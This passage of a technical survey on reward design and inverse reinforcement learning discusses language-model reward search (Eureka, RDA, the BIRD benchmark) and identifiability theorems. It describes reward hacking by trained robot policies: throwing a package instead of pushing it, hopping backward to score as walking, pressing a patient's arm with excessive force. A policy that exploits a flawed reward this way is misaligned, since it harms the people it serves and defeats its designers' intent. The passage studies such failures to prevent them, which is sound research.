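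Pan and colleagues chose these rewards because they were flawed, so five failures out of nine does not estimate how often ordinary rewards fail. The experiment does show that testing a reward with a small network, or early in training, can be misleading. In most tasks, the flawed reward and the true one were positively correlated across episodes, including several tasks where the true reward dropped. The correlation was higher early in training than at the end.

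They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. The detector that did best on COVID policies ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 88 percent of the time. On one set of traffic policies, it did so 57 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

### Language models that write reward code

Most people design rewards by trial and error, and since 2023 researchers have been automating that process with language models. The problem these systems try to solve has a standard formulation that goes back to Singh, Lewis and Barto in 2009:

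R* ∈ argmax over R of E[F(A_M(R))]

Here R is a candidate reward, M is the environment, and A_M(R) is the policy that results from training on R in M. F is the designer's fitness measure, which scores each trained policy. The formula uses the expectation E because training is partly random. For the cube-lifting robot, F could be the share of episodes in which the robot holds the cube up for two seconds.

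In this formulation, a reward is good if training on it produces a policy with a high F. The return the policy earns from R doesn't matter, so a robot that hovers for a return of 100 still has an F of zero. The best reward also depends on the learning algorithm. A reward that works with only one algorithm, which Booth and colleagues would call overfit, can be the best choice here if that algorithm is the one in use.

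Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 search for such rewards:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without the original reward, and writes 16 reward functions in Python.
2. A program trains a policy on each one that runs, and measures its F.
3. The program keeps the reward with the highest F and reports to GPT-4 how each of its terms changed during training.
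4. GPT-4 writes 16 revised versions, and the cycle repeats for five rounds.

Eureka ran its whole search five times for each task, for a total of up to 400 candidate rewards per task. A report on each term of the reward helps GPT-4 identify which part isn't working. On nine of the tasks, replacing this report with only the overall task score, F, lowered the average result by 28.6 percent.

On 24 of 29 tasks (83 percent), Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by the researchers who designed the tasks. The benchmark's designers had tuned the learning algorithm's settings to the human rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage. But Eureka chose its rewards using the same F that decided the final comparison. The result therefore shows that the search is good at finding rewards with a high F, which is useful only if F measures what people want.

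In one experiment by Ma and colleagues, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and described what to change, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. The researchers then showed 20 people videos of the resulting policy and of one trained with Eureka's best reward. A large majority preferred the policy trained with human feedback because its gait was steadier, although it ran a little more slowly.

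The same problem matters more on a physical robot. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a policy can often score higher in simulation by overworking the motors or moving unnaturally. A search that selects for score therefore tends to discard rewards with safety terms, such as a penalty for high torque. Adding a penalty afterwards can make the robot too cautious if the penalty outweighs the other terms. *DrEureka* instead tells the language model at the start to write rewards for stable, smooth motion. This instruction affects which rewards the model writes, but the search still chooses among them by score.

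### Throwing the package

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) gave Eureka an instruction that specified how to do a task as well as what to achieve. A simulated humanoid had to walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep contact with it and push it to a target. Eureka's fitness function, F, measured whether the package reached the target, and the humanoid threw the package there instead of pushing it.

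Their own system, RDA, uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. The model splits the instruction into subtasks, uses videos of each trained policy to score every subtask from 0 to 1, and explains each score. It then rewrites the reward code. In an early round, the humanoid delivered the package every time by leaning its torso against it. The model identified the weak contact from the hands, and its next version of the reward multiplied the term for moving the package by the amount of contact from whichever hand was touching it less, so the term was zero if either hand was off the package.

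Lee and colleagues measured alignment by having another vision-language model, GPT-4.1, rate how well videos matched the instruction. Across four humanoid tasks, RDA scored 0.70 and Eureka 0.47, though Eureka had slightly more successes. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks the gap was much smaller, at 0.95 against 0.87. In an ablation on two tasks, adding the video analysis raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82, so this analysis accounts for most of the improvement. But because RDA also selects rewards using a vision-language model's ratings, the test will not reveal faults that both models miss.

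In a basketball task with RDA, the reward for catching the ball kept the humanoid from trying to throw it, a problem similar to one Popov and colleagues encountered.

Other systems change how the search works or what it covers. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, groups Eureka with Text2Reward, which revises its code using human feedback, and Language to Rewards, which passes the reward to a planner instead of training a policy. *RF-Agent* (2026) organises candidate rewards as a tree and can combine terms from several of them. *EvoNav* (2026) applies a similar search to robot navigation, and *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) searches for the policy's observations as well as its reward.

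### Comparing the methods on equal terms

These systems use different language models, tasks and amounts of training, so their published results are hard to compare. In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced a benchmark called BIRD that implements 14 methods in one program. Its researchers compared six of them on 21 tasks:

- Eureka, RDA and RF-Agent;
- REvolve, which develops several separate populations of rewards instead of keeping one winner;
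- R*, which swaps terms between rewards and refits their numbers;
- CARD, which writes one reward per round and checks, before training on it, that it ranks past successes above past failures.

Ten of the tasks came from Meta-World, in which a robot arm does things like opening drawers, and five from Gym MuJoCo, which has simple simulated bodies such as a one-legged hopper. Four came from Assistax, in which a robot helps a patient, and the last two were walking and crawling in HumanoidBench. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards without seeing the reference reward that comes with each task. Each search trained 40 policies, except CARD's, which trained four.

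REvolve did best overall, though RDA beat it on HumanoidBench. No other method was consistently better than the rest. CARD did worse, but by less than might be expected with a tenth of the training budget. Searches improved less in later rounds, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and the language model mainly adjusted the weights.

The researchers then tested 30 design choices by switching each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD, wherever it applied, across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

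- judging each policy by the checkpoint that earned the most under its own reward, instead of the last one;
- summarising the feedback for the language model;
- using task success as the fitness measure;
- showing the language model the last four turns of the search.

One of these might be a fluke, since testing 30 useless choices with 95 percent intervals would produce 0.75 apparent improvements on average. Several well-known ideas showed no clear benefit, including giving the model the simulator's source code and reporting on each reward term, which had mattered in Eureka's own tests. This suggests that such findings don't carry over reliably, though it doesn't refute the earlier result, because the tasks and the language model were different.

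Next, the researchers tried 24 combinations of choices, starting from RDA and testing on four Meta-World tasks. The final one, ERA-U, adds five choices to RDA:

- the language model explains its design before writing the code;
- the search judges each policy by its best checkpoint under its own reward;
- the vision-language model scores each video twice on a continuous scale;
- it also sees numerical data about the simulator's state;
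- a new reward replaces the current best only if it scores higher.

ERA-U's average success rate on the four tasks was 21 percentage points above RDA's. The combination before it was only 1 point above RDA. The final step changed the checkpoint rule, the stopping rule and the amount of training together, so it's unclear how much each contributed. A second recipe, ERA-S, differs only in ranking rewards by the reference reward, or by task success on Meta-World, instead of by the vision-language model's ratings.

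On average over all 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second. They kept these places when the researchers excluded every task used during development. However, one of the older methods had the best mean score on seven of the 21 tasks.

The researchers also compared the rewards themselves, using a distance that ignores potential shaping and is 0 when two rewards lead to the same optimal policies. On Meta-World, the rewards from Eureka, RDA and CARD were about 0.2 from the reference reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Over five rounds, the search found rewards that were easier to train on but no closer to the reference reward. Distance from the reference reward also had almost no correlation with a reward's benchmark score.

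### What people saw in the videos

Two of the researchers rated 257 video clips of trained policies to check whether high benchmark scores meant good behaviour. They rated every clip for completion (whether the robot did the task) and most clips also for naturalness (whether it did the task in the way they expected). The table compares the completion ratings with the benchmark's scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

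| Tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
| Gym MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |

The correlations for Assistax and HumanoidBench are both weak, but for different reasons. In Assistax, the raters gave higher scores than the benchmark did. They could see the arm reach the patient but often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching the right spot, so the benchmark was probably more accurate. In HumanoidBench, the raters gave lower scores because the robots moved forward in ways that didn't look like walking or crawling, so the problem there seems to be with the benchmark.

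Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench policies earned more than 75 percent of the reference reward, but the robots flailed as they moved forward, and the raters judged all nine policies unnatural. RL may tend to find strange movements even when the reward is sound, so the researchers tested the reward on two policies they wrote by hand, one that hopped while facing backward and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much as the high-scoring trained policies. The reward combines posture, forward speed and low effort, and a policy can evidently score well on this combination without walking.

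In an Assistax task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kN of force, roughly the weight of 300 kg. The policy scored poorly on a reward based on human preferences, which Assistax also includes, but none of the compared methods used that preference-based reward to choose between rewards.

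The study was small, and both raters were among the paper's authors and knew its purpose, although they didn't know which method had produced each clip. They agreed well about completion (a correlation of 0.83) but less about naturalness (0.54), and the naturalness correlation used only 17 clips. Ranking the methods by naturalness would therefore be risky. The main finding is safer, since it takes little expertise to see that a robot hopping backward isn't walking normally. However, only 11 of the 75 clips that the raters considered well completed were also clearly unnatural.

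### Searching with a flawed measure

A better search finds rewards that score higher on F. If the wrong behaviour scores higher on F than the right one, a better search is more likely to find the wrong behaviour.

Suppose that 5 percent of the rewards a language model writes train a robot to hop backward, which scores 0.95, while proper walking scores at most 0.90. A search that picks the highest-scoring of eight rewards has a 34 percent chance of picking one that produces hopping. The chance rises to 87 percent with 40 rewards and 98 percent with 80. Revising the selected reward makes the problem worse, because the next round starts from a reward that already produces hopping.

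If F gives two behaviours the same score, the search has no basis for selecting the right one. Eureka's F counted a thrown package and a pushed one as equally successful, and the search happened to produce throwing. More rounds would not have changed that, because F did not measure how the package got there.

Replacing F with a vision-language model's judgment, as RDA and ERA-U do, adds some of this information but also the model's mistakes. In the BIRD study, the model's ratings of the best policies differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on average, while human ratings differed by about 0.23. So the model's ratings were least reliable when the search had to choose among good policies. The model had also rated some clips that didn't show the outcome, which the researchers noticed only when they looked at the clips.

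The BIRD researchers suspect that stronger search will widen the gap between scores and natural behaviour unless the objective includes naturalness, but they haven't tested this directly. None of their methods, including the two new recipes, was consistently both successful and natural on Assistax and HumanoidBench. The traffic results of Pan and colleagues are consistent with this suspicion, although they strengthened the learner and kept the reward the same.

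Separating F from the reward makes one kind of repair easier, because a training reward has to give the robot feedback it can learn from, while F only has to score finished policies. F can therefore be sparse, slow to compute or partly based on human review, and it can include strict limits, such as a score of zero for any episode in which the robot presses too hard. A force limit would have ruled out the scratching policy, but only if someone had thought to include it, whereas a person demonstrating how to scratch an arm would have pressed gently without being told to.

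## What theory says demonstrations can reveal about a reward

A person who gently scratches a patient's arm shows a robot what to do but not why. The person may want to avoid hurting the patient, or may just be saving effort. A reward based on either motive explains the demonstration, but the two rewards lead to different behaviour on a robot with powerful motors, which can press hard with almost no effort. Theorists have worked out which rewards remain possible even after perfect demonstrations, and when it matters which of them a robot learns.

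### Why many rewards fit the same demonstrations

The zero reward fits any demonstration because it makes every policy optimal, and doubling a reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. A perfectly optimal demonstrator shows which action is best in each state, but not how much better it is than the others.

For this reason, most of the theory assumes a demonstrator who is slightly random and makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking a and then continuing to choose actions this way, and τ sets the amount of randomness. If τ = 1 and the demonstrator chooses left over right 73 percent of the time, Q must be about 1 higher for left than for right. Under a zero reward, the demonstrator would choose each equally often, so these demonstrations rule it out.

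Even then, potential shaping remains. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the optimal policy stays the same if we pick any function of state Φ, the potential, and change the reward to

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why, add up the extra terms over an episode that visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

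The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second −γΦ(s₁), so these terms cancel, as do those for every later state. If Φ is zero at the end of the episode, or if the episode never ends and Φ is bounded, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The robot cannot change its starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the task, potential shaping is the only kind of added term that is certain to preserve the optimal policy. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain this by noting that, without discounting, shaping terms add up to zero around any path that returns to its starting point, so a robot can't gain extra reward by going in circles.

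The hovering reward from the cube-lifting example breaks this rule because it gives the robot 1 for every step beside the cube. Suppose the designer instead uses a potential of 1 beside the cube and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.99. The robot then receives 0.99 when it arrives and loses 0.01 for every step it stays, so it no longer gains by hovering.

Although shaping helps people who write rewards, it makes rewards harder to infer, because shaped and unshaped rewards produce identical demonstrations. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) summarises earlier proofs that, with the slightly random demonstrator, a reward for states and actions can be determined except for shaping. In a world with 100 states and four actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers, and even perfect knowledge of the demonstrator's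 policy leaves 100 of them free.

### A reward that fails when two actions swap

A small example shows how this can go wrong. A robot starts in state A. Action L takes it to G and action R takes it to E, and the episode ends after one step in either state. The true reward is 1 in G and 0 elsewhere, and γ = 0.9, so the return is 0.9 for L and 0 for R.

Shaping this reward with Φ(G) = 1 and Φ = 0 everywhere else makes the reward for taking L at A 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and the reward for being in G 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The returns are the same as before, so no demonstration in this world can distinguish the two rewards.

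Then someone rewires the robot so that L leads to E and R leads to G.

| Reward | Return for L | Return for R | Choice | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, original wiring | 0.9 | 0 | L | 0.9 |
| Shaped reward, original wiring | 0.9 | 0 | L | 0.9 |
| True reward, swapped wiring | 0 | 0.9 | R | 0.9 |
| Shaped reward, swapped wiring | 0.9 | 0 | L | 0 |

The shaped reward still gives 0.9 for L at A and nothing in G, so a robot trained on it misses G. The true reward, which depends only on the state, does transfer.

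The failure depends on the program storing one shaped reward for each state and action, which ties the 0.9 to L. If it stored one for each state, action and next state, the 0.9 would be tied to the move from A to G, whichever action caused it. After the swap, R would earn the 0.9 and the robot would reach G. Potential shaping is harmless under any dynamics as long as the program computes it from the state the robot actually reaches.

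### Disentangled rewards

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a learned reward r′ disentangled if it gives the same optimal policy as the ground-truth reward r under every dynamics T in a set 𝒯:

π\*(r′, T) = π\*(r, T) for all T in 𝒯

The state-only reward in the example is disentangled for both wirings, and the shaped reward is not.

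Their Theorem 5.1 says when demonstrations in one environment are enough. Suppose that the true reward r(s) and the learned reward r′(s) both depend only on the current state, and that r′ explains the demonstrator's behaviour under dynamics T. In symbols, for some function f,

Q\*(r′, T)(s, a) = Q\*(r, T)(s, a) − f(s)

If T also satisfies Fu and colleagues' decomposability condition, then r′(s) = r(s) + constant, and r′ is disentangled for all dynamics.

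The decomposability condition holds if every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if the robot can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them.

Suppose, for example, that a robot on a checkerboard has to move to a neighbouring square at every step. From a white square it can reach only black squares, and from a black square only white ones, so no black square is linked to a white one. A learned reward could then add 0.9 on every black square and subtract 1 on every white square. With γ = 0.9, each bonus cancels the discounted penalty on the next step, so the robot's choices don't change. But if the robot can later wait, it can stay on a black square and collect an extra 0.9 at every step. Letting the robot wait during the demonstrations would have linked the colours and exposed the error.

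Conversely, Theorem 5.2 shows that if the true reward depends only on the state and r′ is disentangled for all dynamics, then r′ must also depend only on the state. The proof swaps two actions, as in the example above, but here the robot keeps returning to the start and loses more on every round.

Both theorems need a qualification. Fu and colleagues state Theorem 5.2 for rewards that may depend on the next state, but it does not hold in general for those, because a shaped reward that uses the actual next state is disentangled without being state-only. The theorem holds for rewards that depend only on the state and action.

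Theorem 5.1 needs dynamics in which each action leads to one definite state. The proof assumes that the demonstrator's choices reveal something about every pair of linked states, which may be false when outcomes are random. Suppose that the robot lands in a random state whatever it does. All states are then linked, but its actions reveal nothing about the reward. (Fu and colleagues do assume deterministic dynamics in a separate proof that AIRL, their learning method, can recover a state-only reward up to a constant.)

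### Robot goals that depend on more than the state

Restricting a reward to states works if the goal is a place or an arrangement of objects, such as a cube on a shelf. Many robot tasks have other requirements:

- Effort depends on the action. Two motor commands can lead to the same position while using different amounts of energy.
- Contact force depends on what happens during the step. The same push produces more force against a table than against a cushion, so even a reward for states and actions may not transfer to a new surface.
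- Smoothness depends on at least two actions in a row, because it concerns how much one command differs from the last.

An engineer can make a reward formally state-only by adding a force reading or the previous command to the state, but this can bring back the ambiguity that the state-only restriction was meant to remove.

Suppose the state in the A, G, E example includes the last command. In the demonstrations, the robot reaches G only after L and E only after R. A reward that depends only on this larger state can be high when the last command was L instead of when the robot is in G, so it still fails after the swap. The decomposability condition also fails, because the demonstrations never include the state "in G after R", so nothing links that state to the others.

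So the theorem covers a robot that must reach a patient's arm. If the robot must also press gently, the theorem applies only if the demonstrations separate force from everything that normally accompanies it.

### Learning from two experts

Watching experts pursue the same goal under different dynamics can also remove the ambiguity. After watching one expert choose L, we don't know whether the reward is for L or for G. If a second expert with the swapped wiring chooses R, the reward must be for G.

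Rolland and colleagues (2022) turned this into an exact condition, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour restate as

rank [E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1

Here |S| is the number of states, and P⁰ and P¹ are the transition probabilities in the two environments. The matrix E copies each state's value to all the actions in that state. The columns of E − γP span all the changes to the reward that leave demonstrations under P unchanged. Each environment has |S| independent changes of this kind, and adding the same constant everywhere is one of them in both environments. If the rank is 2|S| − 1, the environments share no other independent change, and the two experts together determine the reward up to a constant.

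This condition assumes we know both experts' policies exactly. With a finite number of demonstrations, we know them only approximately, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show with a two-state example that this error can make a large difference.

There are two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the true reward is 1 in state 1. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the expert does. In the second, it is 0 with probability 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises this probability to 0.25 + β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero.

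The negated reward, which is −1 in state 1, fits the first expert perfectly, because actions have no effect in the first environment and both rewards predict random choices. In the second environment, with β = 0.01, the true reward predicts that the expert will choose action 0 in state 0 about 49.8 percent of the time, and the negated reward predicts about 50.2 percent. Even after 50,000 recorded choices in that state, the chance of picking the wrong reward would be about one in six.

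The mistake becomes costly under new dynamics, in which action 0 keeps the robot in state 0 and every other choice leads to state 1 for good. Under the true reward, the robot leaves state 0 on about 79 percent of steps. Under the negated reward, it leaves on about 4 percent. The average loss is 4.81, on a scale where one step in state 1 is worth 1 and staying there forever is worth 10. (The paper's formula for the new dynamics puts the choice in state 1 instead, which would give a loss of about 1.1. The version described here reproduces the published 4.81.)

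### How different the two environments must be

The rank condition is either met or not, so it doesn't distinguish β = 0.01 from β = 0.7. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace it with principal angles, which measure how far apart two sets of directions are.

The reward changes that are invisible in one environment, and those that are invisible in another, are like two pages of an open book. The spine represents adding a constant to the reward, which is invisible in both environments. The first principal angle is always zero because the pages share the spine. The second, θ₂, is the angle between the pages. When θ₂ is small, a reward can be far from the true one and still lie close to both pages. With more than two states there are more angles, and θ₂ is the smallest apart from the zero angle that comes from the shared constant.

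If the learned reward is within a distance d of fitting each expert, its distance from the true reward, ignoring constants, is at most

d / sin(θ₂/2)

The error at most doubles when the angle is 60 degrees, but it can grow by a factor of 57 when the angle is 2 degrees. In the two-state example, θ₂ shrinks along with β.

This leads to two guarantees. In both, ε̂ is how far the demonstrators are from optimal under the learned reward, and η and σ are constants that depend on the task and the demonstrator's randomness.

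With two experts, a policy trained on the learned reward loses at most

ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)]

of the true return under any dynamics. A large angle between the experts' environments therefore protects the robot everywhere.

With one expert, the loss in a new environment is at most

(2/η) × max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin²(θ_max)}

where D is the greatest distance between any two rewards under consideration and θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics. This guarantee is useful only if the new environment is similar to the old one.

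The constants in the two-expert formula are too large for an engineer to use it to decide how much data to collect. With γ = 0.9, two actions, rewards between −1 and 1 and τ = 1, the bound multiplies ε̂ by about two trillion, and its remaining factors increase this further. The number of demonstrations needed grows with 1/ε̂², so guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 would take more than 10²⁶ demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that these are worst-case bounds, and that a different model of the demonstrator's randomness avoids the exponential growth.

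The angle itself seems to be a better guide. In their grid-world test, two simulated experts faced winds from different directions. Stronger wind made the environments differ more and increased θ₂, and the learned rewards transferred better to a south wind and to a windless grid with rearranged actions. They used between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each expert, far more than most robotics teams could collect.

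### Choosing where to collect demonstrations

A robotics lab can often change an object's mass or a surface's friction easily, but each demonstration needs a skilled operator. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) therefore let the learning program choose the dynamics for each new demonstration.

The program first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then calculates how much each environment's best policy would change if the reward changed in various ways. An environment is informative if its best policy is sensitive to a part of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. The program asks for the next demonstration in the most informative environment, updates its estimate and repeats.

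Villin and colleagues prove that, after the first phase, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The number of environments affects only the length of the first phase. For an environment outside the set, there is an additional error from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal, and no number of demonstrations can remove it.

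In tests on sets of 100 random mazes with 49 squares each, actively choosing mazes from the start performed as well after 20 demonstrations as cycling through them did after 100. The full two-phase method caught up after about 60, which suggests that the first phase was longer than necessary.

The program often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. The simulated expert wandered at random there, which showed that all the reachable squares were equally good. A person in an unsolvable maze might instead search systematically or give up, so this method may not work with human demonstrators.

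In a second test, the researchers generated random environments with 20 states and five actions. They trained each method on 100 demonstrations and measured its worst loss across 1,000 unseen environments. In the "evenly different" training sets, any two environments differed by a similar amount.

| Method | Evenly different training set (loss × 100) | Unevenly different training set (loss × 100) |
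|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Two-phase method | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling through all environments | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Actively choosing environments mattered mainly when some were much more informative than others. Using several environments helped more in the set where they differed evenly. There, even simply cycling through them reduced the loss from 18.18 to 3.15.

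The last two rows are evidence against the idea that rewards transfer better than policies. When the demonstrations came from a single environment, copying the expert's actions led to a smaller loss than inferring a reward and retraining on it. The learned reward could depend on actions as well as states, so it was susceptible to the kind of error in the A, G, E example.

All these experiments used small environments and simulated experts, and the program was given the experts' degree of randomness. The method also has to find an optimal policy for every candidate environment, which would take a lot of computation for a real robot arm.

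### An impossibility result for transfer

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion for rewards that can depend on the state, the action and the next state. They prove that even if we know the demonstrator's policy exactly, demonstrations under one dynamics cannot guarantee the right optimal policy under any other. The rewards that still fit the demonstrations can be as far apart as possible, so that the best behaviour under one is the worst under another.

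The reason is that a demonstrator responds to the average reward of an action, and many combinations of outcomes have the same average. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a robot on a slippery grid. When it tries to move right, it goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. The following numbers are one way to fill in their example:

- The first reward pays 1 for any move with a rightward part.
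- The second pays −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal.

The average reward for trying to move right is 1 under both functions, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. If leftward moves have the opposite values, every action has the same average reward under both functions. On a floor with good grip, the robot always moves straight, so it goes right under the first function and left under the second.

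The discount factor, γ, causes a similar problem. Suppose a robot can go to its destination directly or through a waypoint, and we add 90 to the reward for reaching the waypoint and subtract 100 from the reward for leaving it on the next step. With γ = 0.9, these changes cancel. With γ = 0.99, they make the route through the waypoint worth 9 less, which could easily change the best route. Engineers often choose γ to make training work well, so they may use a different value from the one they assumed when inferring the reward.

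### Wrong models of the demonstrator

IRL also needs a model of how people turn their goals into actions, and that model is never entirely right. Skalse and Abate work out how wrong each standard model can be before the inferred reward is wrong too.

Unlike the model of a perfectly optimal demonstrator, the Boltzmann-rational model allows for errors. It assumes that people choose better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ\*(s, a)). Here Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards, and β sets how reliably people choose well. The model recovers the correct optimal policies if the real demonstrator tries every action sometimes and chooses the best ones most often.

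If the nervous operator pauses beside the cube on 40 percent of steps and grasps it on 60 percent, the model still ranks grasping above pausing, but if the operator pauses on 80 percent, it ranks pausing higher.

Recovering the correct ranking of all policies is harder than recovering only the best one. With both the Boltzmann-rational model and the slightly random demonstrator from earlier, the ranking stays correct if the assumed amount of randomness is wrong, but any other mistake can make it wrong. The ranking matters in practice because a robot that cannot reach the optimal policy has to settle for another one.

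None of the three models can guarantee a good result if the program is even slightly wrong about the demonstrator's dynamics or discount factor. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where opposite rewards are 1 apart. Arbitrarily small mistakes about the dynamics or discount factor can lead to an error of 0.5, where the learned reward has almost nothing in common with the true one. Such mistakes are likely when a person demonstrates with their own hand or through a remote control, because the program has to guess how hard the person found each movement.

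Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny change in the observed policy can correspond to a completely different reward. Their proof uses rewards close to zero, under which the demonstrator hardly cares what happens, much like the second expert in the two-state example, whose choices differed from a coin toss by about 0.2 percentage points. They point out that such rewards are unlikely in practice and could reasonably be excluded.

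These theorems rule out guarantees, but they don't establish how often IRL fails with real people. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of the demonstrator led to large errors and better models reduced them.

### Why the theorems do not contradict each other

Fu and colleagues prove that a reward learned in one environment can transfer to all others, while Skalse and Abate prove that it may not transfer to any. Both results can hold because they rest on different assumptions.

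| Result | What the reward may depend on | What the demonstrations provide | Where transfer is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, Theorem 5.1 | State | The exact policy in one deterministic environment with all states linked | All dynamics |
| Rank condition | State and action | The exact policies in two environments | All dynamics |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, two experts | State and action | Approximate policies in two sufficiently different environments | All dynamics, with some loss |
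| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, one expert | State and action | An approximate policy in one environment | Similar dynamics, with some loss |
| Skalse and Abate | State, action and next state | The exact policy in one environment | No other dynamics |

When a reward can depend on more things, demonstrations have to determine more numbers. In a maze with 49 squares and five actions, a reward that depends only on the state has 49 numbers, and one that depends on the state and action has 245. A reward that also depends on the next state has 12,005, though most of these are for impossible moves. Demonstrations in one maze can determine at most 196 numbers.

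The last two rows of the table still seem to conflict. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour guarantee transfer to similar dynamics, while Skalse and Abate rule it out for dynamics that differ by any amount. This is partly because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of rewards and Skalse and Abate do not. Suppose the floor in the grid example slips only 1 percent of the time. The second reward can still give −1 for moving straight right, but it then has to give 199 for each slip to keep the average at 1. If no reward can exceed 10, the reward for moving straight right has to be at least 0.91, so the robot still goes right on a floor that never slips.

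Transfer therefore depends on information that demonstrations from one environment do not contain. An engineer has to supply it by deciding that the reward depends only on the state, by limiting the size of the reward, or by collecting demonstrations under other dynamics. The last option is the safest if the goal includes effort or gentleness, because a state-only reward would leave out part of what people want. For example, if an operator scratches an arm with equally gentle pressure using a stiff tool and a soft one, the recordings are much better evidence that force matters than any number of recordings with one tool.

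### Low error is not enough

A real program, unlike the ideal one discussed so far, fits a neural network to a limited set of recordings. Engineers usually judge the network by its average error on similar data. Fluri and colleagues (2025) proved that a low average error does not guarantee low regret.

For example, suppose a reward model scores 1,000 recorded attempts at lifting a cube, where the correct score is 1 for a lift and 0 for anything else. It scores 999 correctly. In the remaining attempt, the robot wedges the cube against its own arm, and the model gives this a 1 instead of a 0, so its average error is 0.001.

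If RL finds the wedging behaviour, which may be easier to learn than a proper lift, the robot can wedge the cube every time. The learned reward gives each of these attempts a perfect score, although the true score is 0. Its average error on the robot's new behaviour is therefore 1, a thousand times its average error on the recordings. Collecting a million more attempts with the same mix of behaviour would leave the average error on the recordings just as low, because wedging would still make up only one attempt in a thousand.

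An error below 0.001 would have ruled out this mistake, but only because the data included wedging. Skilled demonstrators almost never wedge a cube against the arm. A reward model trained only on their recordings can have no error on them and still score wedging as highly as lifting. AIRL is meant to avoid this by also training the reward model on the policy's own attempts, which include some of the behaviour that optimization produces.

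## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and its transfer experiments

AIRL trains a policy and a classifier against each other. The classifier learns to tell demonstrations from the policy's attempts, and the policy learns to produce attempts that look like demonstrations. Fu and colleagues built a reward into the classifier's formula, so an engineer can extract the reward after training and use it to train a new policy in another environment.

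### The methods that led to AIRL

Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, assumes that a demonstrator is exponentially more likely to choose trajectories with a higher total reward. If every action has one definite result, then

P(trajectory) = exp(total reward) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(total reward) over all possible trajectories. With only three possible trajectories, worth 2, 1 and 0, the demonstrator would choose them 67, 24 and 9 percent of the time. A program learns the reward by making the recorded demonstrations as probable as possible. This raises the reward for what the demonstrator did and lowers it for whatever else the current reward would make likely.

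Z is hard to compute because it sums over every possible action sequence, and a robot choosing among four actions at each of 100 steps has about 10⁶⁰ of them. Arnob (2020), in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the early method worked only on small problems with known dynamics.

In guided cost learning, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) used a neural network for the reward and estimated Z from a sample of trajectories. A policy trained on the current reward generates the trajectories, so most of them have high reward and contribute most to Z. The algorithm then weights each trajectory to correct for how often the policy produces it.

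Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon published the same year, uses a classifier in place of the reward network. The classifier outputs D(s, a), the estimated probability that an action came from the demonstrations. The policy receives a reward such as −log(1 − D), which is higher for actions that look more like the expert's.

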